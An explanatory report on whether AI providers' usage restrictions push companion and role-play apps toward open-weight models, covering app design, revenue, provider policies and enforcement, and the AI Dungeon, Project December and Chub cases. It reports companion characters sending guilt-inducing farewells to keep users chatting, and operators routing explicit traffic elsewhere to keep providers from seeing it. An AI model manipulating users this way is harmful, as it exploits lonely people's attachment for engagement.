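# Companion and social apps that leave restricted AI providers for open-weight or self-trained models

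## What is the argument that restrictions drive companion apps away?

A companion app is a chat app in which the user talks with a lasting simulated friend, partner or character. Well-known examples are Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Talkie. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 110 platforms that people use for companionship, of which 49 were romantic or sexual products and seven were general assistants such as ChatGPT. Companion apps are a type of engagement app, as are role-play games and social apps with chat characters. Engagement apps earn more when users spend more time on them or become more attached to them.

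In a companion app, a large language model generates the character's replies. The company that builds the app, called the operator, often rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and accepts the provider's usage policy, a set of contractual rules on what operators and their users may do with the model. These rules may forbid some things that the app's users want. People often argue that stricter rules achieve nothing, because the operator can switch to a model that the policy doesn't cover. The effect of switching depends on how the app works.

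### One message through a companion app

Suppose a woman tells her companion app that her boss shouted at her. Her message goes to the operator's servers before it reaches the model. Software there may check it for signs that she is a minor or in danger, and may block it or reply with a helpline number.

The software then fetches the captain's description, a page of text that developers often call a character card. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of safety testing for companions, includes instructions for writing a card that gives the character an identity, a speaking style and a role in the user's life, such as roommate, mentor or "possessive lover". The card addresses the character as "you" because it is written only for the model.

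For memory, *Mikasa* (2026), a companion with an anime-style personality, keeps a database of events, preferences and facts about the relationship. When a message arrives, the app looks for stored entries close to it in meaning and pastes them into the prompt, the text that the model receives, so that the captain can use the boss's name in a reply.

The user's own sentence is a small part of the prompt. *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (2025) describes a research system whose template allots 300 tokens (word fragments) to the character, 600 to retrieved memories, 100 to notes on emotion and who is present, and 500 to recent conversation. The system assembles the prompt in about half a second.

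The operator sends all this to the provider through an API, the interface that carries text to the model and replies back. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, meaning the operator resends the whole conversation each time. (A beta feature can hold a conversation on Anthropic's side, but it expires five minutes after the last request.) The earlier replies in that history don't have to come from Claude, Anthropic's model. So the captain's past is mostly stored in the operator's database, and the operator can give it to a different model. Some apps leave a little more with the provider. Mikasa, for example, relies on OpenAI's interface for memory within a session.

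The provider's training shaped how the model responds to the captain's card and to the woman's distress. The provider can also run classifiers, programs that check text for breaches of policy. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that with Claude 4 and later models, classifiers can cut off a reply while the model is still producing it, and the operator gets a refusal code. If the reply gets through, the operator can still filter it before she sees it.

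After a September 2025 resolution, the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, used its *Order to File a Special Report* to ask companion companies about much the same parts: system prompts (standing instructions such as the captain's card), filters, memories, chat history, and whether the model was their own or a third party's. That last answer determines who controls the lower half of this table.

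| Part of the app | Who controls it on a rented model | Who controls it on a model the operator runs itself |
|---|---|---|
| Character card and stored memory | Mostly the operator | The operator |
| Checks on messages before and after the model | The operator | The operator |
| The model's trained behaviour | The provider | The operator, who can retrain the model |
| Classifiers around the model | The provider, plus any the operator adds | The operator, if it installs any |
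| Usage policy | The provider | No API provider; other parties may set terms |

A provider can therefore restrict an app by contract, by training or by classifier. The contract can cover the app's users as well as its developer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, applies both to the operators who build on its API and to end users. If the captain runs on Claude, the policy covers the woman at her phone, though she has probably never heard of it.

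### How the apps earn money

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, list advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases as the usual sources of income, and note that all of them benefit when users stay engaged for longer. For example, Seewa AI, a one-man app described in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), gives away ten messages a day and sells subscriptions at $12.49 and $24.99 a month. Users are more likely to reach the free limit, and so have a reason to subscribe, when they are confiding in the app than when they send only a few messages a day.

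Other operators sell features. HereHaven, described in the same article, lets everyone send unlimited messages but charges for longer replies and extra personas. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular apps and found in-app currency in all of them. In Paradot, a user who clicked to see the memories her companion was supposedly forming got a sales pitch for an upgrade, which only works on someone who cares what the companion remembers. According to Qian and colleagues, some platforms put explicit content behind a subscription, and some pay the creators of popular characters by measures such as message count.

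"Long sessions" only roughly describes what makes operators money, though. On the sites that Qian and colleagues classed as mixed-use, visits averaged about six minutes, but users came back around 16 times a month. Each reply also costs the operator money, so it may lose money on a free user who chats all night and ignores the advertisements. On Google Play's *Character AI* page in March 2026, the company answered a complaint about advertisements by citing the expense of running millions of daily chats. In *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*, 404 Media reported tighter limits for the company's free users.

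Keeping people in a conversation can also backfire. De Freitas and colleagues tested replies that play on guilt or curiosity when a user tries to say goodbye. These replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, but they also made people more inclined to quit the app. The operator wants users to keep returning and eventually pay, and long, intimate sessions are one way to achieve that.

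A usage policy can hurt a companion app's business. A ban on sexual role-play would remove a product that some of these apps sell, and a rule against encouraging dependence would directly threaten their income. But the cost of generating replies also gives operators a reason to look for a different model, even if they don't object to the policy, which makes it harder to tell why an app switched.

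### Where an operator can get a model

Renting a model through a provider's API is the easiest way to start, because the operator needs no specialised hardware and no staff who know how to train models. The provider keeps the weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, and it can change the model or close the operator's account.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers. An operator can download them and run the model on its own or rented machines, and the developer has no technical way to switch off a copy the operator already has. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, and the download includes that training, but the operator can alter it.

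Operators usually alter an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data they choose. An operator might use several thousand conversations that its users rated highly, to make the captain warmer or less likely to break character. Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse less often, or more often. It is a far smaller job than training from scratch because the model already handles language. When training from scratch, the operator starts with random numbers as weights and has to supply the text, computing power and expertise to turn them into a working model.

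Companies tend to say "our own model" in both cases. Here a self-trained model means one that the operator either trained from scratch or adapted substantially with its own data, and the text specifies which wherever the difference matters. (Fine-tuning a rented model through the provider's service, where the provider offers it, is a third arrangement and leaves the weights with the provider.)

Character.AI started with models it had developed itself and later turned to open models from Meta, DeepSeek and others, according to *Character.AI*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. In this report, migration means that an operator moves some or all of its traffic from a restricted provider to another model. Character.AI's switch does not count because the company was not leaving another provider's usage policy.

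### The argument in five premises

The argument is about operators that change models. One example is AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that once ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 and later left it. Users changing apps is a separate matter. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism describes people leaving Character.AI for laxer rivals after it tightened its rules, which can happen without any operator changing its model.

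1. The restrictions bind. They stop operators from offering something that users want. A rule that the provider never enforces does not bind, and neither does a rule against content the app had no interest in. The relevant facts are the wording of the policies, how often companion apps run into refusals, and what providers do to operators that break the rules.

2. Operators can replace the model. The replacement has to be good enough to keep the users and cheap enough to run. Prices, engineering work, conversation quality and the number of users who stay after a switch would all bear on this. A complete switch isn't necessary, since an operator can practise routing, which means sending different requests to different models, and move only the conversations that the provider would refuse.

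3. Operators replace it because of the restrictions. They might equally leave over price or speed, or because the provider retired a model their users liked. Good evidence would be a departure soon after a new rule, with reasons the operator gave at the time. Better still would be a comparison with similar apps that the rule did not affect: if they left at the same rate, the rule probably wasn't the cause.

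4. No comparable rules apply afterwards. To check this, one would look at the licences of open-weight models and the terms of hosting companies, app stores and payment firms, then at the law, and ask of each whether anybody enforces it against companion apps.

5. Users, taken together, end up no safer than if the provider had never imposed the restriction. This calls for running the same conversations on both models with the app's own character cards and filters in place, and ideally for records of what happened to real users.

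The fifth premise does not follow from the fourth. An operator might keep good filters without any outside rules because a scandal would ruin it, or pick a model that handles a suicidal user badly despite being bound by many rules. Someone can therefore accept that restrictions make apps leave and that nobody regulates the apps afterwards, and still reject the conclusion.

### Useless or harmful?

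People often conclude from these premises both that the restrictions are useless and that they do harm. The restrictions are useless if users end up no safer. The claim that they do harm is stronger and needs its own evidence, because it requires that users end up less safe.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 in every 1,000 of an app's conversations would go badly on the provider's model without the restriction, and 4 would with it. The operator then moves the app to another model. To judge what the restriction did for this app's users, the replacement model's rate should be compared with the original 10. If 10 in 1,000 conversations go badly on the replacement, the restriction achieved nothing for them. If 15 do, it made things worse. If 7 do, it did some good even though the app left, perhaps because the new model came with decent safety training. Anyone who compared the replacement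 only with the restricted model would see a rise from 4 to 7 and wrongly conclude that the restriction did harm.

The overall effect also depends on the apps that stay. Suppose two apps of equal size both start at 10. One accepts the restriction and drops to 4, while the other leaves and rises to 15. The average is then 9.5, slightly lower than before. The restriction does harm overall only if the damage at the app that left outweighs the gain at the app that stayed, which depends on how much use migrates. A later section works out the tipping point, called the break-even share. The outcome also depends on whether people keep using the app that left. If the captain becomes dull on his new model and half his users give up on him, there are fewer conversations that can go wrong.

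The claim that restrictions are harmful also depends more on the operator's motive for leaving than the claim that they are useless. If an operator would have left anyway for a cheaper model, the restriction did nothing for its users after the move, so it is fair to call the restriction useless for that app. But any harm on the cheaper model would have happened without the restriction too.

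## What do frontier providers forbid companion apps to do, and how do they enforce it?

The argument's first premise is that providers' restrictions constrain companion apps. This is clearly true of explicit sexual content on some providers' models. It is much less true of the techniques that keep people talking, because the policies mostly regulate what a model writes and barely regulate an app's efforts to retain its users.

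Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their usage policies in October 2026. Anthropic's new version takes effect on 12 November, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. The new version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) takes effect on 20 November. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud under its own code of conduct, version 2.0 of which dates from April 2025.

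| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft (Azure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | Ban, with no exception for adults | No general ban for adults; ban on sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content | Ban, which extends to romantic chatbots |
| Minors | Operators may serve them if they add safeguards | Operators may serve them if they add safeguards | Ban on sexual content involving children; no separate rules for apps with young users |
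| Emotional manipulation | Ban on manipulative techniques that impair decision-making | Ban on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities | Ban on subliminal techniques and on exploiting certain vulnerabilities, where harm follows or is likely |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | At the start of each session or in the interface | No separate rule for adult users; ban on deceit | Wherever users might otherwise take it for a person |
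| Training on outputs | Ban unless Anthropic authorises it | Ban for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Not covered in the code |
| Resale of access | Ban on unauthorised resale and proxying | Intermediaries need approval | Not covered in the code |

### Sex and romance

Anthropic's policy forbids operators and their users from having Claude depict sex acts, write about fetishes or "engage in erotic chats", with no exception for fiction. Customers can apply to Anthropic for looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it lists no such programme for adult content. The policy doesn't list romance itself as prohibited, so a companion character on Claude can be a user's boyfriend as long as the scenes aren't sexually explicit.

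Anthropic also writes that it doesn't categorically prohibit use by any "industry or line of business", as long as the use itself complies with its rules. On a plain reading, a company that sells erotic role-play can keep Claude for ordinary conversations and send explicit ones to another model. Anthropic would then lose only part of the app's traffic.

Azure customers have less room. Microsoft prohibits chatbots that are "erotic, romantic, or used for erotic or romantic purposes", so a companion character can't be a boyfriend even if the conversation stays chaste. Microsoft also bars its services from sexually explicit applications, and customers may not use the service to present prohibited content alongside other material or to make money from it. An operator that kept the innocent chats on Azure and routed the erotic ones elsewhere would probably still be in breach. Customers also may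 not let users create their own chatbots without oversight, which is a problem for any role-play app built on user-made characters.

OpenAI's policy has no general ban on erotic content for adults, but it prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and the sexualisation of anyone under 18. OpenAI decides separately what it trains its models to refuse, so they may refuse content that the policy allows. The company also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its users or anyone else.

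An operator can offer a romantic companion on an OpenAI model through OpenAI's own API, but Microsoft's code of conduct forbids it on Azure. An operator blocked by the Azure rule can switch to OpenAI's API and keep the same model.

### Users under 18

All three companies forbid sexual content about children, and Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly extend the ban to role-play. The ban applies whether or not the user is an adult. The providers have different rules for apps whose users are children or teenagers.

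OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says that the company prohibits exposing minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content, and that its child-safety rules apply to developers who build on its models. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires operators to take reasonable steps to keep content age-appropriate, which may include disclosures about AI, content filters, and monitoring with a way to escalate high-risk conversations. The guidance mentions age assurance (establishing a user's age) "where required or otherwise appropriate". It also recommends OpenAI's current flagship models for young users because they have the latest protections. A small app that answers thousands of free messages a day may not be able to afford them.

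Anthropic gives organisations serving minors a similar list of measures, starting with age verification, and may also supply a child-safety system prompt that they should use. Like OpenAI, it says that safeguards "may include" these measures, so an operator could argue that it complies without checking anyone's age. Apps that are declared adults-only but never check ages are a harder case, because their operators can claim that this guidance doesn't apply to them.

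Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, forbids operators to use the Gemini API in any app that people under 18 are likely to use, whatever age the app officially requires. The operator of a companion app full of anime characters and popular with teenagers would have trouble arguing that the rule doesn't cover it. Adding filters wouldn't help, because the rule makes no exception for apps with safeguards.

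### Passing for a human, or for a therapist

Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, which can make a companion less convincing. A line at the start of each session or somewhere in the interface is enough, and the operator needn't name Claude. Anthropic also bans fake personas that convince people they are talking to a human, with an exception for clearly disclosed fiction. A character such as a sea captain can therefore presumably reminisce about his childhood, provided the app has made clear that the companion is an AI.

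The rules on professional advice are stricter. If a companion character assesses a user for depression or suggests a treatment, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review that recommendation before the user receives it, which is impossible in a live chat. General wellness content, such as advice on sleep and stress, is exempt. OpenAI likewise bans tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. An operator also may not imply that the AI holds credentials, so a role-play app with a "licensed therapist" character would have to rewrite that character's description.

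### Rules on engagement

The rules described so far concern content, and a reviewer can check compliance with most of them by reading the conversation. A rule on engagement would cover how an app keeps its users, including how often it sends notifications, whether it rewards daily streaks, what it charges for a character's memory, and how it reacts when someone tries to leave. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft don't address any of these practices by name, and none of them forbids operators to encourage emotional dependence. They rely instead on general bans on manipulation.

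Suppose the woman types goodnight and the captain replies that he'll sit alone in the dark until she comes back, the kind of farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested. Anthropic prohibits products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The reply is manipulative, and replies like it change what people do. But someone would have to show that it impaired her decision, and the operator could answer that she understood perfectly well what the captain was doing. A separate Anthropic rule covers deceptive techniques intended to cause emotional harm, but an operator who only wants her to subscribe hardly has that intent.

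OpenAI's wording is broader. Its customers may not use its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities, whether or not this impairs their decisions. The goodnight reply falls under that ban more easily, and on a strict reading the ban might also cover a captain who merely mentions that he missed her. Microsoft's clause on exploitation is narrower. It covers only vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. It is unclear whether loneliness counts as such a "situation".

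One Anthropic rule, in a section on surveillance, relates more closely to how companions work. Operators may not develop techniques that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons or with the person's consent, such as an opt-in within a consumer app. Read literally, the rule would cover a companion that keeps notes on its user's mood, though an opt-in screen would probably meet the consent exception.

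The first premise therefore holds only for some apps. An app that sells explicit role-play can't run that product on Claude or Azure without breaching their terms. These contracts give far less reason to leave if an app depends on users' attachment instead, unless a provider starts to interpret its manipulation clause strictly.

### Taking the transcripts along

Two further rules affect operators that want to leave, though neither concerns what users see. One bans training other models on a provider's outputs. An operator that replaces a rented model would naturally fine-tune the new one on the app's old conversations. If the rented model wrote the companion character's half of those conversations, that half is provider output and falls under the ban.

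Anthropic forbids using its models' outputs to train any AI model without prior authorisation. OpenAI's ban applies to models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own, which would seem to include a model that an operator builds to replace OpenAI's. From 20 November, the policy explicitly covers using an OpenAI model to label, rank or filter someone else's training data. The ban also applies when outputs from ordinary product use are later used for training.

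The policy still permits evaluation and benchmarking. An operator may choose among three candidate replacements by having an OpenAI model score them, but it may not use the scores for training. These provider rules don't restrict training on the users' own messages, since those aren't outputs. But the messages would teach a model how the woman talks, when the operator needs one that talks like the captain.

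These bans make leaving harder for an operator that obeys them. They are difficult to enforce against an operator that ignores them, because the training happens on its own machines and may begin after it has stopped sending traffic to the provider. Closing the account doesn't deter a customer that has already left, so the provider's remaining option is a legal claim. Under an older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, customers owned the outputs but could not use them to develop competing models. A customer that broke this restriction also lost the usual protection against claims for indirect damages, such as lost profits.

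Providers also restrict resale. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale and proxying of Claude, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. OpenAI requires prior approval for intermediaries, which are services such as OpenRouter that pass requests on to providers' models. *We're updating our Usage Policies*, OpenAI's summary of the November changes, lists this requirement separately from the restrictions that OpenAI says it is only clarifying. An ordinary companion app doesn't need approval merely because it runs on an OpenAI model. The rule matters to operators that reach the model through an intermediary, because the intermediary can make it harder for the provider to tell which app sent a message.

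### What the provider can see

Providers enforce their rules in three ways, each using different information: they train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor traffic automatically, and act against customers' accounts.

A model trained to refuse can base its decision only on the text in the prompt, so it cannot check a statement in the captain's card that the user is a verified adult. OpenAI can do more in its own product, ChatGPT, which estimates from usage patterns whether an account holder is a minor and, if so, avoids immersive romantic role-play, according to GuardML's blog summary *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*. The woman's account is with the companion app, so OpenAI has no ChatGPT history from which to estimate her age, and age checks are left to the app's operator.

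Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* tells operators that the company monitors API usage for violations. Monitoring can cover many requests from the same customer, so it can reveal patterns in messages that look ambiguous one by one. A high rate of violations is more informative about an app than any single message. Anthropic's policy notes that a blocked reply doesn't by itself show a violation, which is sensible because a frightened user asking for help and a user seeking forbidden content can trigger the same classifier.

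Anthropic says it will periodically audit organisations that serve minors. If an organisation has a high violation rate and lacks the recommended safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to add them, and may suspend or close the account if the operator doesn't comply or the rate stays high. For other customers, Anthropic's policy lists warnings, slowing down or capping requests, suspension and termination. OpenAI also reserves the right to audit organisations that serve minors, and it moves from warnings to suspension for repeated or serious non-compliance. Customers can appeal against OpenAI's decisions. Under its older business terms, OpenAI also had to make reasonable efforts to notify customers and give them a chance to fix the problem before it cut off access.

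Provider enforcement doesn't reach much of a companion app, because the provider doesn't receive the price list, the streak counter, the timing of notifications or the screen that offers to sell the captain's memories. It may see some parts. If the operator has the model write the notifications, their text passes through the API, and a card that instructs the captain to make the user feel guilty about leaving appears in every prompt. But an operator can build most retention tactics in ordinary code. Anthropic more or less concedes this in its child-safety guidance, which tells developers that they are best placed to deal with the risks of their own product because they control its design, user base and content flows.

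Providers see even less when an app splits its conversations between models. If an app sends its explicit conversations to an open-weight model and the rest to Claude, Anthropic sees only the rest. The violation rate Anthropic observes falls and an audit becomes less likely, although the app as a whole may not have changed.

Privacy rules can have a similar effect. OpenAI requires operators to set up zero data retention, under which it doesn't store API traffic, before they process personal data of children under 13. This protects the children's data, but presumably also leaves OpenAI with less to review afterwards for the youngest users.

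### Have the rules tightened since 2021?

Developers can now launch a companion app on OpenAI's models without prior approval, and OpenAI checks for violations afterwards. The company's changelog goes back to February 2021, when it clarified that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators. In March 2021 it added detailed case-by-case requirements. Developers then had to submit their apps and wait for approval. In October 2022 OpenAI removed the wait for apps that complied with its policies, and two weeks later it dropped registration and began using a mix of automated and manual monitoring.

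In November 2024, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* still required customers to register and stay within the uses they had declared. It also banned chatbots "used for companionship purposes", romantic or not. The 2025 code no longer has those words, so it apparently allows platonic companions. But Microsoft expanded its ban on sexually graphic material to explicitly include suggestive content.

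Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (May 2024) loosened the company's rules on minors by letting organisations use its API in products for young people if they added safety features and disclosed that they used AI. Anthropic's own consumer products remained closed to under-18s.

Anthropic's later revisions don't seem to have been mainly about companion apps. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) highlighted changes on cybersecurity, political content, law enforcement and high-risk advice, and most of the October 2026 revision covers similar matters. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks policy changes with automated summaries, the 2026 revision added the sentence about lines of business and the explicit references to warning customers and limiting their access. These changes favour companion operators, if anybody. A new ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty towards Anthropic's models could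 affect their users, such as someone who torments the captain every evening for no reason. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reported that dark creative themes remain permitted and that the ban is enforced mainly through Claude's ability to end a conversation.

Anthropic's early Acceptable Use Policy already banned training on outputs. It covered customers' prompts as well as the model's replies, so the present wording is narrower. OpenAI's ban has become more detailed. Its older business terms barred models that compete with its products, except for classifiers that customers kept to themselves. The new policy specifically lists labels, rankings, rewards and filtering, and it binds customers who supply such material even if someone else trains the model.

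## Which apps have moved, and were restrictions the reason?

In 2021, two operators that had built apps on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 left because of OpenAI's restrictions. They were Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon, and Jason Rohrer, a game designer who ran a chatbot site called Project December. These cases are the best support for the argument's third premise, that operators change models because of the restrictions. Other apps that people cite alongside them started on open-weight models or switched for different reasons, and the figures on the wider market can't separate the effect of restrictions from that of price.

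### AI Dungeon leaves OpenAI

In AI Dungeon, the player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), the game launched in December 2019 on an earlier OpenAI model that anyone could download, and its developer, Latitude, added GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude and advertised the game as an example of what its technology could do.

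Many players used that freedom to write erotica. One player found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, and downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021. In a sample of 188,000 adventures, 31% contained words that suggested explicit sex, so even a slightly oversensitive filter would interrupt a lot of people.

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of how the dispute began. OpenAI told Wired that a new monitoring system found in April that some players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude writes in *OpenAI and Filters* that it became aware of such stories itself, among those players had published, and approached OpenAI. OpenAI then banned this content, and Latitude supported the ban and still had it in its own policies in 2023.

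Latitude and OpenAI fell out over enforcement. By Latitude's account, OpenAI told it to either build its own filter at very short notice or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex in general and fantasy violence. Latitude feared that OpenAI would shut it down, so it rushed out its own filter without warning players. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* (Mitchell, 2022) dates the launch to 26 April 2021. Soon afterwards, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology, so the option of using its own filter may not have lasted long.

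The filter worked badly. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without triggering a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player whose character, a mother, couldn't hug her children goodbye before work. Latitude's software also banned players automatically, some by mistake.

Latitude says that OpenAI's rules also required its staff to review players' stories by hand. Vice reported that if a flagged story seemed to break the rules, moderators might read the player's other stories too. This upset people who had written only about adults and had assumed that nobody else would see it. One player, who had been using the game to deal with having been sexually abused as a child, told Vice that the change was like discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom.

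Players found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had learned from unsafe data too. The game could therefore produce banned content that players hadn't asked for, and some players lost their accounts over passages the model had generated.

### Where AI Dungeon went

Latitude ended the human review in August 2021. It also replaced OpenAI as its main provider, apparently in stages. At the time of the dispute, the game had a free model, Griffin, and a better one for subscribers, Dragon. A roadmap Latitude published later lists a new Griffin, "a fine-tuned GPT-J model", as already launched and a new Dragon as still to come.

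The research group EleutherAI released GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, in mid-2021, shortly after the dispute over the filter. According to InfoQ (2021), it was about as accurate on common tests as the GPT-3 version closest to it in size, though OpenAI also sold access to a much larger one. GPT-J's developer called it the best publicly available model of its kind. If the dispute had happened a year earlier, Latitude would have had to use a weaker model.

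Only free players moved to an open-weight model, which Latitude could run without a provider's permission. Latitude's *Product Updates* (2023) calls the model that new subscribers had been getting "AI21 Dragon". AI21 is another company that sells access to its own models through an API, so by then paying players had moved from one API to another, and the new provider could set its own rules.

Even the change of model for free players may not count as a migration. Mitchell describes the old Griffin as running on GPT-2, the earlier model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. If that was still true in 2021, Latitude replaced one open model with another for free players, and only the paid tier moved away from OpenAI's restrictions.

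Cost could also have been a reason. In an interview on the programming podcast CodeNewbie, Rohrer recalled GPT-3's price as roughly six cents per thousand words. OpenAI charged for both input and output text, which is expensive for any app that resends a long history with every message. He also said AI Dungeon's creator had often faced computing bills of $20,000 a month when the game offered free demos. A company with bills like that would have been interested in GPT-J whatever OpenAI's policy was.

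Restrictions still look like the main reason. Latitude lists the change of provider among the things it did differently after the dispute, along with stricter privacy demands on its partners and a design that no longer depends on a single provider. Latitude wrote the list afterwards and had an interest in sharing the blame with OpenAI, but the order of events supports it. Neither company says that OpenAI closed Latitude's account, so Latitude appears to have left under pressure without being forced out.

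After leaving OpenAI, Latitude kept the ban that had started the dispute, but AI Dungeon's players escaped human review of their private stories and the filter that OpenAI would have imposed. People who cite AI Dungeon as proof that apps leave to escape content rules tend to miss that the ban remained.

### The return to OpenAI

Two years later Latitude was using an OpenAI model again. According to its product notes for 6 October 2023, it changed the default model for new subscribers from AI21's to ChatGPT, first in a test version of the game and a few days later for everyone on the new platform. Players who wanted uncensored stories had to choose a different model.

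According to Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* (2023), each account had one of three settings. "Safe" kept out sexual and violent content, "Moderate" reduced it, and "Mature" left it in for players who confirmed they were adults. ChatGPT was available only on Safe and Moderate. A player who switched to Mature was supposed to get a prompt to pick another model, and the October notes include fixes for cases in which ChatGPT and Mature were on together.

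If AI Dungeon hosted the sea captain, the woman could talk to him through ChatGPT about her day at work. Once she chose Mature, the app would ask her to switch him to a different model, so OpenAI would lose only the erotic conversations.

Latitude's *AI Models and Change Log* (2024) shows that it began testing two other models, the open-weight MythoMax and Mixtral, in December 2023 and released them fully in January. On 20 February 2024 it started trials of both OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Tiefighter, another open-weight model. By then Latitude was offering models from a restricted provider alongside open-weight ones.

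The 2023 arrangement is better evidence about restrictions than the 2021 departure. In 2021 the model's price, its quality and the players' trust in the company all changed at once. In 2023 Latitude, with the same engineers and the same prices, allowed ChatGPT on some settings, such as Safe, but not on Mature. Price can't explain the difference, since ChatGPT cost no more to run on Mature than on Safe. Latitude doesn't give a reason for the limit, but the obvious one is a restriction on what OpenAI would permit or what ChatGPT would write.

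### Project December

Project December let people chat with characters they described themselves or with ready-made ones. The best-known ready-made character was Samantha, a warm and curious companion. In July 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle published the story of a man who had used the site to simulate his dead fiancée, and many new users joined.

According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. OpenAI was concerned that people could train their own bots to be racist or overtly sexual, and told him to water the project down or close it. Its terms included an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, partly because he considered talking with an AI the most private conversation a person could have, and OpenAI began cutting off his access to GPT-3.

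Reports differ on what happened next. Futurism wrote that Samantha kept running on weaker models until Rohrer decided to end the project. Mitchell, writing four months later, noted that Rohrer had moved Project December to the "G4 engine", and cited a post from 3 September 2021, two days after Rohrer had announced Samantha's "death sentence". Rohrer may have retired the character but kept the site. Gadgets 360 (2021) reproduced a later post in which he accused OpenAI of searching all its customers' prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing the matching accounts, a claim supported only by his word.

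Rohrer told CodeNewbie that, before he left OpenAI, his site already offered characters on GPT-2 as well as GPT-3, and that GPT-3 used up a customer's credits six times as fast. If cost had been his reason for leaving, he could have dropped GPT-3 at any time, but he asked OpenAI for more of it. This makes Project December a clearer example than AI Dungeon of an operator leaving because of restrictions, though Rohrer ran the site alone and his product was worse after he left.

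Surveillance was a large part of both disputes. Latitude accepted the content ban and Rohrer wanted to leave his users alone, but both ran into trouble when OpenAI wanted software or staff to check private conversations. A provider could reduce that conflict by monitoring less intrusively, without loosening its content rules.

Both cases also date from when OpenAI approved apps one by one. An operator launching today is more likely to get a refusal from the model, or an automated warning about its violation rate, than a personal ultimatum. It also has far better open models to switch to. The two cases show that restrictions can make an operator leave, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens in 2026.

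### Apps that had no provider to leave

Many of the apps that people call uncensored never moved. Weiss and Sternlicht (2024), in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, describe Chub, a site of role-play characters made by its users. Its founder, who goes by Lore, told them he built it because Character.AI wouldn't allow certain things. Chub opened in March 2023 as a catalogue of characters and made little money. In July it added a paid chat service built on Llama 2, Meta's new open-weight model, and by January 2024 Lore put its revenue at more than $1 million a year.

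Chub's chat service began on an open-weight model, so Chub did not migrate. Its homepage advertised uncensored alternatives from $5 a month with the line "Banned from OpenAI?", but this was aimed at individual users changing services. Lore's complaint was about the rules of Character.AI, a rival app that ran on its own models at the time.

A restriction can push use onto open-weight models even if no operator leaves a restricted provider, because new operators start on those models and attract the users whom restricted apps turn away. Chub is an example, and a count of only the apps that left a provider would miss it. Weiss and Sternlicht found that the most popular scenarios on Chub were sexual role-play involving children, and that the founder didn't moderate the prompts behind them.

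The founders of seven services besides Chub, including Janitor AI, DreamGF and GirlfriendGPT, told Weiss and Sternlicht that they used Meta's models or had used them in the past. The creator of a chatbot called Allie cited Llama's lack of moderation, but also its quality and the number of developers working with it. Lore mentioned its licence, which allowed commercial use. When an open-weight model is free, good and unmoderated, an interview with the founder is unlikely to reveal which of these qualities was decisive.

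Some operators stayed with OpenAI and tried not to get caught. Connor Cone, chief technology officer of the companion company MyPeach.ai, told Weiss and Sternlicht that many smaller competitors "sat on top of ChatGPT and were playing Whac-a-Mole with OpenAI". Janitor AI's founder said that GPT-4 was the best model for companions if prompted correctly. If he was right, operators had a reason to tolerate OpenAI's rules, or evade them, even after Llama became available.

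Companion apps existed before there were large commercial models to rent. Replika has let people chat with companions since 2016, about four years before OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. So not every companion app began with a restricted provider and then left it.

### Character.AI gives up its own models

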